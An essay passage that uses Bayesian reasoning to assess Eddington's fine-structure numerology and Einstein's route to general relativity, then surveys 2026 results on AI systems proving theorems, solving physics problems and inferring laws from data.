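Nobody knows how many formulas Eddington tried, but the strength of the evidence also depends on which ones he would have accepted. With an array of 16 rows, he could have counted the symmetrical terms (136) or the antisymmetrical ones (120). In 1930 he was willing to add one, and subtracting one would have been no stranger. These options give 6 of the 100 whole numbers, so a match at 137 gives a ratio of at most 17, or four bits of evidence. If he could also have chosen the size of the array and counted all its entries, the options give 28 of the 100, and the match is worth less than two bits.

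More precision doesn't help if the formulas become more flexible as well. The equation

x⁴ − 136x³ − 136x² − 818x + 1 = 0

has a solution at 137.035999168, within half a standard error of the best current measurement. It has no accepted physics behind it. Each step in the coefficient 818 shifts the solution by about 0.00005, and the other coefficients allow finer and coarser adjustments, so a patient search will find something.

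### What the extra unit should have cost

Eddington's miss in 1929 was not a good reason to drop the theory. The measured value, 137.1, was three probable errors from his prediction of 136. That is about two standard errors, and a true theory misses by at least that much about one time in twenty. If the rival view was that the constant could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, the measurement favoured 136 by nearly 10 to 1, before any allowance for other formulas.

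It was also not foolish to distrust laboratory measurements. SciPython lists the accepted charge of the electron in 1929 as (1.5911 ± 0.0016) × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. The modern value is 1.6022 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, which is higher by nearly seven times the stated error.

Eddington's mistake was to count 137 as a success. A reader in 1929 who took the theory seriously might have given 136 a probability of 90% if the theory was right, and spread the other 10% evenly over ten nearby whole numbers, including 137, in case Eddington had miscounted. That gives 137 a probability of 1%, the same as it would get from someone with no theory who considered every whole number from 101 to 200 equally likely. If measurements had settled on 136, the reader's odds on the theory would have risen by a factor of 90. The measurements settled near 137 instead, which left the odds unchanged. A reader who had put 99% on 136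 and divided the last 1% in the same way would have had to cut the odds on the theory by a factor of ten.

Eddington doesn't deserve full credit for 137, because he had first predicted 136 and wrote his derivations of 137 after he knew the answer.

### Whether a tentative holder would have given up

The current value of the inverse fine-structure constant is 137.035999177, with a standard error of 0.000000021. Eddington's 137 is about 1.7 million standard errors away, which rules it out under any reasonable prior. But Eddington didn't have this evidence. In the 1940s the measured value was 137.009, with a standard error of about 0.024, which fits exactly 137 slightly better than it fits the current value.

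A calibrated Bayesian could have moved towards Eddington's view without any error in reasoning. A measurement of 137.009 favours the hypothesis that the inverse of the fine-structure constant is some whole number, over the hypothesis that it could be any value, by nearly 16 to 1. A prior of 10% on whole numbers would have risen to about 64%, and a prior of 1% to about 14%. Measurements did not exclude a whole number until the 1950s, when they were accurate to about a thousandth and put the value near 137.037.

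Several of Eddington's contemporaries held his physics tentatively. Caldin set aside the claim to certainty and considered what remained a brilliant theory of immense scientific importance, whose probability rose with every constant it matched. Jeffreys, a leading authority on probable inference, left the question open in 1948. A reviewer in The Spectator (1947) doubted that Eddington had escaped from observation but thought he was undeniably on the track of something profoundly important. All three avoided Eddington's overconfidence but still took seriously a theory that was false.

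The judgment of physicists who understood quantum mechanics was better evidence. Suppose they would reject a sound derivation one time in ten and an unsound one nine times in ten. Their rejection then counts against the theory by 9 to 1, and a reader who had given it a 10% chance should have lowered that to about 1%. This evidence was available by the Polish conference in 1938, and the repeated repairs to the argument were also evidence against it. Eddington made little use of it. He told Dingle that people would understand him when they realized that they had to. According to Kragh, 70% of the references in Eddington's papers on the theory were to his own work, compared with about 10% in a typical physics paper of the period.

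Eddington therefore lost a good deal through overconfidence. Had he doubted his theory more, he would have had reason to abandon it within ten years, and he might have spent his last years studying the stars. He would still not have found out why the constant has its value, which physicists continue to measure without an accepted derivation. He was probably also wrong to think that the number seen in ordinary experiments is fundamental. As the physicist Sean Carroll explains on the blog Preposterous Universe, the electric charge we observe at low energies results from complicated processes at higher ones. In collisions energetic enough to make the heavy particles that carry the weak nuclear force, the inverse constant is about 128. Eddington could not have known this in 1929, and giving his own hypothesis a lower probability would not have suggested it to him.

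## Einstein: one method, one success and a long failure

Proponents of the AI claim cite Einstein most often. When he completed general relativity in November 1915, there was little observational evidence that a new theory of gravity was needed, though the theory did explain an old anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Einstein later said he had found it by looking for simple mathematics. He spent about thirty years looking for a wider theory in the same way and never found one.

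### How much evidence it takes to find a theory

*Einstein's Arrogance* (Yudkowsky, 2007) recounts how a journalist asked Einstein in 1919 what he would do if Eddington's eclipse measurements of starlight contradicted his theory. Einstein replied, "Then I would feel sorry for the good Lord. The theory is correct." The story seems to come from the later recollections of a student, Ilse Rosenthal-Schneider. Yudkowsky argues that Einstein may have been entitled to this confidence.

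Raising one of 100 million equally likely theories above 50% probability takes about 27 bits of evidence. Yudkowsky reasons that anyone who picks out the right theory, even by a hunch, must already have about that much, because a brain can't find a target without information about where it is. Einstein is also unlikely to have had only just enough evidence to notice the theory, such as 29.5 bits when 29.3 were needed. He probably had far more, and so had good reason to be nearly certain of the theory before anyone tested it.

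The economist Robin Hanson objected in the first comment that most theorists believe in their theories and are wrong, so Einstein could have been "a lucky draw from the same process". Suppose a hundred theorists each have 20 bits of evidence, which cuts the 100 million theories to about a hundred, and each picks a different one. One of them will probably be right and become famous. That theorist had about three quarters of the evidence needed to identify the right theory, but should have been only 1% confident in the choice.

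Defenders of the essay answer that theorists don't propose quintillions of wrong theories for every right one, so those who succeed must have had a lot of evidence. They add that Einstein had already been right about special relativity. These replies make pure luck implausible, but they don't show that he had enough evidence to be sure. In the example, the probability is still only 1% before the last seven bits, which raise it to 57%. By 1919 Einstein also knew that his theory fitted Mercury's orbit, so a better test of Yudkowsky's argument is how sure Einstein was in the years before he had that result, when his theory was wrong.

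### What Einstein had to work with

Einstein's oldest evidence was that all bodies fall with the same acceleration. In Newton's terms, a body's gravitational mass, which determines how hard gravity pulls on it, equals its inertial mass, which determines how hard it is to accelerate. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, reports that Newton had confirmed this to one part in a thousand and Loránd Eötvös later to one part in a billion. Eötvös's result gives about 29 bits of evidence for a theory that requires equality over one that allows any ratio between, say, 0.5 and 1.5. It doesn't favour Einstein's theory over others that require equality, including Newton's if the equality is added as an extra law.

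Einstein also had special relativity, his 1905 theory, in which no influence travels faster than light. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, emphasizes that Newtonian gravity faced no empirical crisis, since astronomers blamed the anomaly in Mercury's orbit on an unseen planet. But Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, so the experiments that supported special relativity were also evidence against Newton's theory. Any replacement had to agree with Newton's theory wherever gravity is weak and bodies move slowly. This condition, the Newtonian limit, let Einstein use two centuries of astronomy without redoing it.

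He also required that energy and momentum be conserved. *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics* (Norton, 2020) describes a case in which this requirement made him change a theory. Early in 1912 Einstein had a theory in which the speed of light varied from place to place and acted as the gravitational potential. He found that it violated the conservation of momentum, and repaired it by counting the energy of the gravitational field as a source of gravity alongside matter. He did so reluctantly, because the repair weakened the equivalence of gravity and acceleration he had started from.

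Some of his more famous principles were wrong. He hoped that the distribution of matter would fully determine inertia, and that all motion, including acceleration, would be relative. Neither holds in general relativity. In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky describes Einstein as first eliminating absolute speed, because nobody in a closed room can detect it, and then trying to eliminate absolute acceleration. The second project failed in the form Einstein intended, but it led him to the right theory.

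### The theory of 1913

In 1912 Einstein began working with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, who introduced him to the mathematics of curved spaces. They wanted equations that were generally covariant, meaning they keep the same form in any coordinate system. *Nature is the Realisation of the Simplest Conceivable Mathematical Ideas* (Norton, 2000) describes two strategies in Einstein's notebook. He could start from Newton's law and energy conservation and then check for covariance, or start from covariant expressions for curvature and then check whether they met those physical requirements.

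The second strategy nearly succeeded. The notebook contains equations that Einstein published on 4 November 1915, three weeks before the final ones, but he initially rejected them because he thought they failed the physical checks. Among other mistakes, he assumed that space stays flat when gravity is weak. In June 1913 he and Grossmann published different equations, in what historians call the *Entwurf* (outline) theory. Einstein had derived them from the conservation of energy and momentum by a method that he believed gave a unique answer, but they were not generally covariant.

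Two months later he found an argument that generally covariant equations were unacceptable anyway. Suppose the coordinates change only inside a region of spacetime that contains no matter, and the change fades out at the edge. Because covariant equations hold in any coordinates, the altered description of gravity also solves them in the old coordinates. The matter outside is the same but the field inside seems different, so Einstein concluded that matter wouldn't determine the field. The mathematics of this "hole argument" is correct, but the argument treats two descriptions of one situation as two situations. Every clock reading and every meeting of two particles is the same in both descriptions. Einstein gave this answer only after he had finished the theory.

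In March 1914 Einstein wrote to his friend Michele Besso that the physical route had proved "the only feasible one", and that he no longer doubted the theory, whether or not the coming solar eclipse confirmed it. **Einstein was as dismissive of an eclipse test in 1914, when his theory was wrong, as in 1919, when it was right.** His 1914 theory, known as the *Entwurf* theory, predicted only half the correct bending of starlight. A German expedition went to Crimea to measure the bending that August, but the outbreak of the First World War prevented the observations.

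Norton (2016) argues that Einstein could trust his outrageous ideas because long preparation had shown him that nothing else would work. In 1914 he also believed that nothing else would work, but he had mistakenly eliminated the right answer. At least three theories, including one by the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström, fitted the equal fall of bodies, special relativity, the Newtonian limit and the conservation laws.

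| Theory | Extra turning of Mercury's orbit (arcseconds per century) | Bending of starlight at the sun's edge (arcseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Nordström, 1913 | −7 | 0 |
| *Entwurf*, 1913 | 18 | 0.87 |
| General relativity, 1915 | 43 | 1.75 |
| Observed | 43 | 1.75 |

General covariance alone would not have decided the matter, because in 1914 Einstein and Adriaan Fokker put Nordström's theory into covariant form too. Einstein and Besso had calculated the figure of 18 arcseconds in 1913. According to Norton, the shortfall was not yet a serious defect, since no other theory did better.

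### November 1915

In September 1915 Einstein found that the *Entwurf* equations didn't work for rotating coordinates, which he had wanted them to cover. In October he found a flaw in his published 1914 argument that they were the only possible equations. He then sent the Prussian Academy four papers in four weeks, while the mathematician David Hilbert worked on the same problem.

In modern notation, a simple covariant equation for gravity has the form

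Rμν + aRgμν = κTμν

where Rμν and R measure curvature, gμν gives distances and times, Tμν describes matter and energy, and a is an unknown number. By an identity that Einstein did not yet know, the left side satisfies the conservation law only if (½ + a) multiplied by the rate of change of R is zero. Either a is −½ or R is the same everywhere. On 11 November Einstein in effect chose a = 0, and made R zero by supposing that all matter was electromagnetic. On 25 November he added the missing term, which made a equal to −½, and no longer needed that supposition. The two versions agree in empty space, so the change did not affect the calculation for Mercury that he had presented on 18 November.

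Historians disagree about how Einstein reached his final field equations. Norton (2000) credits the mathematics, because Einstein wrote at the time that he had gone back to covariance after losing faith in his old equations. Janssen and Renn (2015), in *Arch and scaffold*, think he kept most of the physical framework of the *Entwurf* theory and changed one part, the formula for the gravitational field. Einstein called his old formula a "fateful prejudice" and the new one the key to the solution. Janssen and Renn admit that no document settles which came first, the change of formula or the return to the mathematics. He needed both, since the mathematics ensured covariance and the physical framework ensured conservation of energy and momentum.

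The agreement with Mercury was better evidence than Eddington's 137, because the Newtonian limit had already fixed κ and left Einstein nothing to adjust. He quoted the astronomers' figure as 45 arcseconds, give or take 5. If that 5 is a standard error and nothing else disturbs Mercury, the observation favours general relativity's 43 over the *Entwurf* theory's 18 by about two million to one. If there is an even chance that unseen matter near the sun adds anything up to 100 arcseconds, the ratio falls to about 8 to 1. Unseen matter could therefore account for the *Entwurf* theory's shortfall, much as the softness of real bodies was used to explain away the failures of Descartes's collision rules.

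From early 1912, Einstein published five sets of equations for gravity before he reached the right one. Someone who knew only that record might have given the sixth set one chance in seven of being right. Mercury's observed precession was about seven times as likely under the new theory as under a vague rival that allowed any value in a range of 100 arcseconds. That evidence would have raised the new theory's probability to about 55%. Einstein had reason to be more confident than that, because the new equations avoided known faults of the old ones, but his record didn't justify certainty.

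The same numbers support part of Yudkowsky's argument. If Einstein started with 100 million equally probable theories, raising one of them to a one-in-seven chance would have taken about 24 bits of evidence. He had most of the evidence he needed, and his mistakes in using it delayed him by more than two years. An ideal reasoner with the same evidence might have finished in 1913.

### Deduction from phenomena

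Some philosophers argue that Einstein's evidence, together with general principles, strictly implied his equations. Newton called this general method deduction from phenomena. *Science and Certainty* (Norton 1994) gives a simple example. Observing several black ravens does not by itself prove that all ravens are black, but it does if one adds the premise that all ravens have the same colour. The inference is then deductive, and any doubt about the conclusion becomes doubt about the added premise, which needs its own evidence.

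*Meta-Empirical Support for Eliminative Reasoning* (McCoy, 2021) quotes the philosopher Jon Dorling's version of the argument for general relativity. Einstein assumed that gravity is the curvature of spacetime and that matter's energy and momentum determine it. Dorling adds that the equations must contain second derivatives only to the first power, as Newton's do, and that energy and momentum must be conserved. Those conditions require the coefficient a to be −½, and the Newtonian limit then gives the value of the constant κ.

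Dorling's deduction requires every term that describes curvature to contain second derivatives. Without this premise, the equations can also include the cosmological constant term, Λgμν. Einstein left it out in 1915, added it in 1917 to keep the universe from expanding or collapsing, and later dropped it. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which a small positive Λ would explain. Both deductions are valid, so only observation can decide between them.

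If five general premises are independent and each is 90% probable, the chance that all five are true is 59%, and a conclusion validly deduced from them is at least that probable. McCoy complains that Dorling and Norton call such premises plausible or uncontroversial without showing how probable they are. Norton's remedy is to start from a very large set of possible theories. McCoy replies that a set of every logical possibility would leave nothing to deduce, and that nobody has explained how large the set should be. Magnus (2008), in *Demonstrative Induction and the Skeleton of Inference*, argues more generally that a reasoner can place the risk of error in the premises or in the rules of inference but can't avoid it.

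The *Entwurf* theory illustrates that risk, because Einstein also thought he had deduced its equations uniquely. For the correct theory, most of the evidence went into choosing to describe gravity as curvature, which left few possible equations. Zahavy similarly thinks a language model that started from Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, and that the hard part is finding those assumptions.

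### Gravity as a particle

Later physicists derived Einstein's equations without assuming that spacetime is curved. Richard Feynman, Steven Weinberg and Stanley Deser each worked out a version between about 1960 and 1970. They started with the flat spacetime of special relativity and a particle that carries gravity, as photons carry the electromagnetic force.

The particle must have no mass, or almost none, because gravity closely follows the inverse-square law across the solar system. Its spin, a quantity that quantum theory restricts to certain values, must be even, because the exchange of odd-spin particles makes like charges repel. A massless particle of spin 0 would give a theory like Nordström's, in which gravity doesn't bend light. Spins above 2 can't produce a long-range force of this kind, so the spin must be 2.

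The equations for a massless spin-2 field are consistent only if its source conserves energy and momentum. Matter alone doesn't, because it exchanges energy with the field, so the field's own energy must be part of the source. Including it adds a term to the equations, which changes the field's energy and requires a further term. This infinite series of terms adds up to general relativity. Einstein had taken a similar step in 1912, when he first counted gravity's energy as a source. *Einstein's Physical Strategy, Energy Conservation, Symmetries, and Stability* (Pitts 2016) compares Einstein's strategy with these later derivations and finds similar themes, including the Newtonian limit and the conservation of energy.

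This derivation makes general relativity look almost inevitable, but its premises contain a lot of physics. It assumes special relativity, quantum theory's classification of particles, an attractive long-range force, and the bending of light, which astronomers first measured in 1919. It also assumes that terms with more than two derivatives are too small to matter. An AI trained on modern physics would have all these premises, unlike a machine given only three frames of a falling apple, but its training would also have included general relativity.

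### Thirty years of unified field theory

Early in 1912 Einstein distrusted mathematical beauty. He admitted to Besso that the formulas in Max Abraham's new theory of gravity had "bluffed" him for two weeks, and he blamed the theory's failure on "considerations of mathematical beauty". His experience in November 1915 changed his mind. In his Herbert Spencer lecture at Oxford in 1933, he said that nature realizes "the simplest conceivable mathematical ideas" and that "pure thought can grasp reality, as the ancients dreamed".

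As evidence, Einstein said that the simplest laws for a curved four-dimensional spacetime are those of general relativity, and that a similar search for simple laws leads to Maxwell's laws of electromagnetism. He already knew both sets of laws when he made this argument, and general relativity had taken him eight years to find. Janssen and Renn call his later account of that discovery "highly misleading". Like the historian Jeroen van Dongen, they connect the account with his need to justify his search for a unified field theory.

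That theory was supposed to combine gravity and electromagnetism and, as Begun (2015) notes, to resolve conceptual problems in quantum mechanics. Between 1923 and his death in 1955 Einstein tried at least six versions. Some added a fifth dimension, and others changed the geometry of the usual four. In December 1929 Wolfgang Pauli offered to bet that Einstein would abandon his latest version within a year. Einstein abandoned it after about two years and wrote to Pauli that Pauli had been right.

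Einstein, unlike Eddington, gave up theories that failed. He said in the Oxford lecture that experience was still the only test of whether a mathematical construction was useful in physics. His confidence was in the method, much as Huygens kept the mechanical philosophy while changing his mechanisms. Doubting each theory more would hardly have helped, because the right answer wasn't among those he considered. Experiments from the 1930s onward showed that atomic nuclei involve two further forces, which his programme left out. He also hoped to derive quantum effects from a field theory instead of starting with them.

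### One success in how many attempts

Norton (2000) doubts that Einstein's success shows that nature is mathematically simple. Mathematicians often simplify the notation for a theory after physicists have found it, as they did for quantum mechanics. Physicists are also more likely to discover laws that have simple formulas, so textbooks would be full of such laws even if many others were complicated. And a poor method can succeed once by luck, so one success isn't enough to show that a method is good.

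Suppose that a good method finds a true theory half the time and a poor one finds it a tenth of the time. If Einstein's success in 1915 is treated as one randomly chosen attempt, it favours the good method by 5 to 1. Adding six failed unified theories shifts the odds to nearly 7 to 1 in favour of the poor method. Citing only 1915 because it succeeded gives no evidence about the success rate, since either method would eventually produce a success to cite.

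These attempts were not independent or equally difficult, so the calculation is rough. Unifying all of physics may be harder than explaining gravity, and Einstein worked on it without the experimental clues he needed. Mathematical reasoning has had other successes, including Dirac's equation for the electron, which predicted antimatter. But if Janssen and Renn are right, general relativity doesn't count as a success for mathematics alone, and Einstein's own record with that method is no successes in six attempts.

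## What AI systems have shown: proof, calculation and finding laws

Researchers can measure how often an AI system succeeds by giving it the same task many times, or fifty different tasks, whereas Einstein's search for a theory of gravity can't be rerun to see how often his method would have worked. By late 2026 AI systems had found proofs for some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and could calculate the consequences of known physics about as well as specialists. There is less evidence on whether they can find an unknown law from observations, and the results are more mixed.

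### Proofs that a computer can check

Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeros of a certain function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread, all have a real part of 1/2, apart from the negative even integers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

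According to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organizations that support Lean certified the proof the next day. Two tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was the Riemann hypothesis, because a flawless proof of a slightly different statement would not have counted. Separate programs then checked the steps. Physicists have no equivalent of the first check, because they have no library of the true laws of nature to compare a theory with.

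The finished proof is a deduction, but finding it took guesswork. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Alpöge's account, in which he saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the matching situation for the primes. A proof already existed for a similar hypothesis about a different number system. That proof relies on a function vanishing several times over at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested that the chain should have √X links for primes up to X. Alpöge expected that suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

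Claude therefore contributed ideas as well as routine steps. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says an OpenAI model's October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis combined many things that people had already toyed with. The proof of the full hypothesis struck him, at first glance, as completely different.

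A wrong guess does little harm in mathematics, because the attempted proof fails or the checker rejects it. Evidence in physics is rarely so decisive, as the case of Mercury's orbit showed. Yudkowsky, whom thezvi also quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, by contrast, raises the possibility that this kind of ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

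Even on Yudkowsky's view, the Riemann proof supports only the modest reading of the falling-apple claim, which is that a machine might write down Einstein's equations while exploring mathematics. The proof doesn't make three webcam frames stronger evidence.

Famous successes can also give a misleading idea of how often a system succeeds. thezvi's post notes that people could once suspect AI of solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it, but that they had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the one to watch. That makes it better evidence than a success selected afterwards, but measuring a success rate requires a fixed list of problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) uses 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. It reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two with one attempt at each conjecture, for roughly $20,000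 of computing. Further attempts with larger budgets brought the total to five and the cost to over $220,000. The model made 172 complete attempts on 56 of the others without resolving any.

### Fifty physics problems

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists and gave them to five AI agents. A world expert could solve a typical problem in a day or less, but experts in neighbouring specialities would take much longer. One problem takes a published calculation about a black hole stretched into a string in five-dimensional spacetime and asks for the result in four dimensions. One of the physicists who did the original calculation needed about a day to adapt it.

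GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web access, at an average cost of under $3 each, and 46 without it. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. The other three agents solved 34, 27 and 21 with web access. The specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions to several other problems that Astra had seemed to fail, and the corrected answers agreed with Astra's.

Because most scores hardly changed without web access, Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Nearly all the problems name or describe a theory and ask for a consequence of it. Other collections also tend to pose problems of this kind. The 36 physics problems in *OpenProblemBench* (2026), which contains only unanswered questions, come from fields such as quantum information and gauge theory, and some are heavily mathematical.

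Physicists usually do concrete calculations late in the work, after someone has built a theory and found a good question to ask about it. Chandra and colleagues point out that agents working alone had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, although they had in mathematics. In their experience, agents that have to propose new problems dwell on details that a physicist would find uninteresting, and are poor at switching to an easier problem when the original is too hard. They didn't measure this, and accept that other researchers may have had different experiences. It can also take a long time to get evidence for a sound derivation. The derivation in Chandrasekaran's November 2026 preprint on quantum gravity has not yet been tested.

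### The equation behind a curve

The problem that Astra missed went from evidence to law. It showed a curve and asked for a differential equation that would produce it, with no derivative of order greater than 1, at most five terms, and round coefficients between −1000 and 1000. None of the five agents solved it. The curve had come from this equation:

f′(t) = D^(1/5) f(t) − 5 D^(1/3) f(t) + 500 f(t − 1) + 550

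The terms with D are fractional derivatives. Roughly, D^(1/3) is an operation that gives the ordinary derivative when applied three times. The delay term f(t − 1) makes the rate of change depend on the value of f one unit of time earlier. Many physicists would not call this a differential equation, and Chandra and colleagues admit that the answer plays on the phrase. They included the problem because researchers sometimes have to relax their starting assumptions to explain slightly imprecise data.

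The curve covers the time from 0 to 5, but the equation also needs values from before time 0, where the function was −1.1. Since 500 × (−1.1) + 550 = 0, the delayed term and the constant cancel until time 1 and do not affect the first fifth of the curve. If "round" means whole, there are also about 3 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose the five coefficients, not counting the choice of which terms they belong to.

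Other equations also fit the curve, and Chandra and colleagues would have accepted any that matched it well by eye. In a separate chat, Astra did guess that the equation needed fractional and delay terms, so it could look beyond ordinary equations. It failed at a later stage, when it didn't search thoroughly for the right numbers. A single ambiguous problem can't show how often this happens, because even a model that could solve half of all such problems would fail on any given one half the time.

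### Five invented worlds

ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a more direct test of finding laws. In June 2026 ARIA, a British research funding agency, built five virtual worlds, each with around five rules unlike those on Earth. An AI system called Albert has three to six simulated instruments in each world and up to 24 hours. One copy of the underlying model proposes hypotheses and experiments, another chooses what to test, and another operates the instruments. Albert submits a theory when it judges it has found all the rules or when time runs out.

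| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relationships | all but one rule | all rules |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | at most 3 of 5 in each | at most 3 of 5 in each |

In ecology, genetics and physics, there were rules that no model found. If every world has exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at most 16. OpenAI now has stronger models than GPT-5.5, and ARIA saw a large improvement over the six months before its test, so these scores are probably too low for December's models.

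The scores also overstate how well the models usually do, because ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. A model that found all five rules in one run out of five would have about a 49% chance of a perfect score. ARIA keeps the rules secret so that they don't end up in training data, but this means outsiders can't judge how strange they are. ARIA also worries that if AI models helped to design the worlds, their help may have made the worlds easier for AI models to work out.

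Still, GPT-5.5 could not have looked up the chemistry of a world that ARIA had just invented. It had to propose rules and test them, and it found all five. This counts against the view that language models can only repeat or rearrange laws they have read about. But Albert could change one thing at a time and see what happened, which nobody can do with three frames of video. The test is better evidence that AI can do science than that it can infer laws from a little passive data.

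### Predicting orbits without finding the law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a model learns from passive data about planets. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, on ten million simulated sequences of positions in different solar systems. It learned to predict the next position almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation a prediction accounts for, and 1 is perfect.)

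Vafa and colleagues then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. For orbits in our own solar system they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions elsewhere were poor. They also trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find out what law its predictions followed. For one sample of solar systems the best formula was

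F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

where m₁ is a mass. Distance doesn't appear in it at all. The right side always lies between 0.54 and 1, so this force never varies by as much as a factor of two, whereas real gravity becomes a hundred times weaker at ten times the distance. Each of the five samples gave a different formula, and none was Newton's.

When Vafa and colleagues gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's formula every time, so the method could have found the right law. The original model had learned to continue orbits without learning anything that worked like a law of gravity. Kepler similarly described the planets' orbits very accurately without knowing the force behind them.

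Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *From Kepler to Newton*. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it learned this badly. Liu and colleagues instead fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small random errors to the training data so that the model's mistakes wouldn't build up. The new model predicted well by fitting ellipses, but it still had only a rough representation of the force.

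The remaining change was to let the model see only the last two positions. In Newton's mechanics, over a short time Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is the position and a the acceleration. The same arithmetic gives the acceleration of a falling apple from three frames. A model that sees only two positions has hardly any curve to continue, so it needs the acceleration, and in these simulations the acceleration depended only on where the planet was. Liu and colleagues then looked inside each network for quantities that matched the force or the shape of the ellipse.

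| Positions the model sees | Match with the force (R²) | Match with the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

This result is less of a discovery by the machine than it seems. Liu and colleagues limited the model to two positions because they already knew that Newton's equation needs only two, so in Bayesian terms they supplied part of the law as a prior. The network did not output an equation, and they had to know what a force was before they could look for one inside it. The model that was given a hundred positions predicted the orbits better, so anyone judging by accuracy on this data would have chosen the one that used ellipses. Newton's law has the advantage of also covering situations unlike the training data, but Liu and colleagues only speculate that their model would too.

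Supplying even more physics can improve predictions. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained a similar planetary model to estimate angular momentum, a quantity that stays constant along an orbit, which improved its forecasts. For images of a swinging pendulum, they built the general form of the equations of motion into the model, and the typical error in the pendulum's angle over 400 steps fell from 0.88 to 0.22 radians (about 50 to 13 degrees). But better estimates of a physical quantity did not always lead to better long forecasts. In these experiments, the models used physics that the researchers had provided.

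All these networks are small and specialised. Unlike Albert, they can't propose a hypothesis in words or choose an experiment, so larger systems wouldn't necessarily fail as they did. Their failures still show that near-perfect prediction is weak evidence that a system has found a law.

### Whether a language model can jump

Zahavy doubts that larger language models could have found general relativity. In January 2026, he added a third kind of inference to the argument, which the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction and which means proposing a new explanation for a surprising result. Zahavy argues that Einstein could not have found his theory by generalising from data, because Newton's theory left so few errors to correct. He argues that Einstein could not have deduced his starting assumptions either, because a deduction has to start from them.

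According to Zahavy, Einstein arrived at the equivalence of gravity and acceleration by imagining what a physicist would feel in a closed box accelerating through empty space. Zahavy thinks language models are "structurally incapable" of this step because they have words for physical experiences but no experiences. He suggests they might learn to do it in realistic simulations where they can intervene.

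Abduction in this sense adds new hypotheses, and Zahavy is right that this is a separate task from weighing existing ones. His claim that Einstein had almost no error to work with is weaker, because the evidence for special relativity already counted against Newton. Zahavy grants that an AI could notice the contradiction between Newton's absolute time and the constant speed of light.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, object that physical experience isn't always necessary. In 1900 Max Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed amounts, an idea no bodily sensation could have suggested. Balani and Panda also report two other replies to Zahavy. Zheng-Xin points to the later derivation of general relativity from a spin-2 particle, which needs no imagined box. Farmer argues that people can sometimes recognise from a diagram or formula alone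 that two separately developed ideas are the same, and that the equality of gravitational and inertial mass may be such a case.

Balani and Panda are less convincing when they claim that Planck had no data to generalise from. He found his radiation formula in October 1900 by fitting it to new measurements from Berlin, and worked out his new assumption about fixed amounts of energy over the following weeks, while trying to explain why the formula worked. Language models are already good at both fitting formulas to data and searching for derivations. Balani and Panda nevertheless think the models lack something deeper, a physical mechanism that gives errors serious enough consequences to force the models to give up a rule.

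*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) divides the jump into four steps and tests two of them: whether a model will abandon its usual answer when new conditions rule it out, and whether it then finds a correct one. Three of its fourteen models gave the usual answer in 106 of 108 cases when nothing ruled it out, and the correct alternative in 159 of 162 cases when something did. This shows the models aren't limited to the most familiar answer. However, the test supplied the conditions, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself that a theory of gravity should treat acceleration and gravity alike.

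Zahavy argues from one historical case and from general features of language models. In both the chemistry world and Claude's suggestion about theta lifts, the model proposed something it could not simply have looked up. Both are evidence against the "structurally incapable" claim, although neither was as large a step as Einstein's.

### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a more direct test in 2026, which is to train a model only on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it can reach general relativity. Current models can't be tested this way because their training data includes Einstein's work. Michael Hla has made an attempt with historical text, and so have Levine, Duvenaud and Radford.

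Einstein published the idea that acceleration mimics gravity in a review article in 1907, so a model trained on everything written before 1911 could read about the step Zahavy considers hardest. It would still have to connect that idea with the mathematics of curved space and find the right equations, which took Einstein until 1915. A test of whether a model could reach the 1907 idea on its own would need training text that stops before the review appeared.

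The people who run the test can also give away part of the answer without meaning to. If they collect 10,000 replies from the model and announce the one that looks most like general relativity, their choice supplies about 13 bits of information from their own knowledge of the theory. Leading questions and a modern preface in a scanned book have the same effect. A fair test would make the model choose its best theory before anyone compared it with Einstein's.

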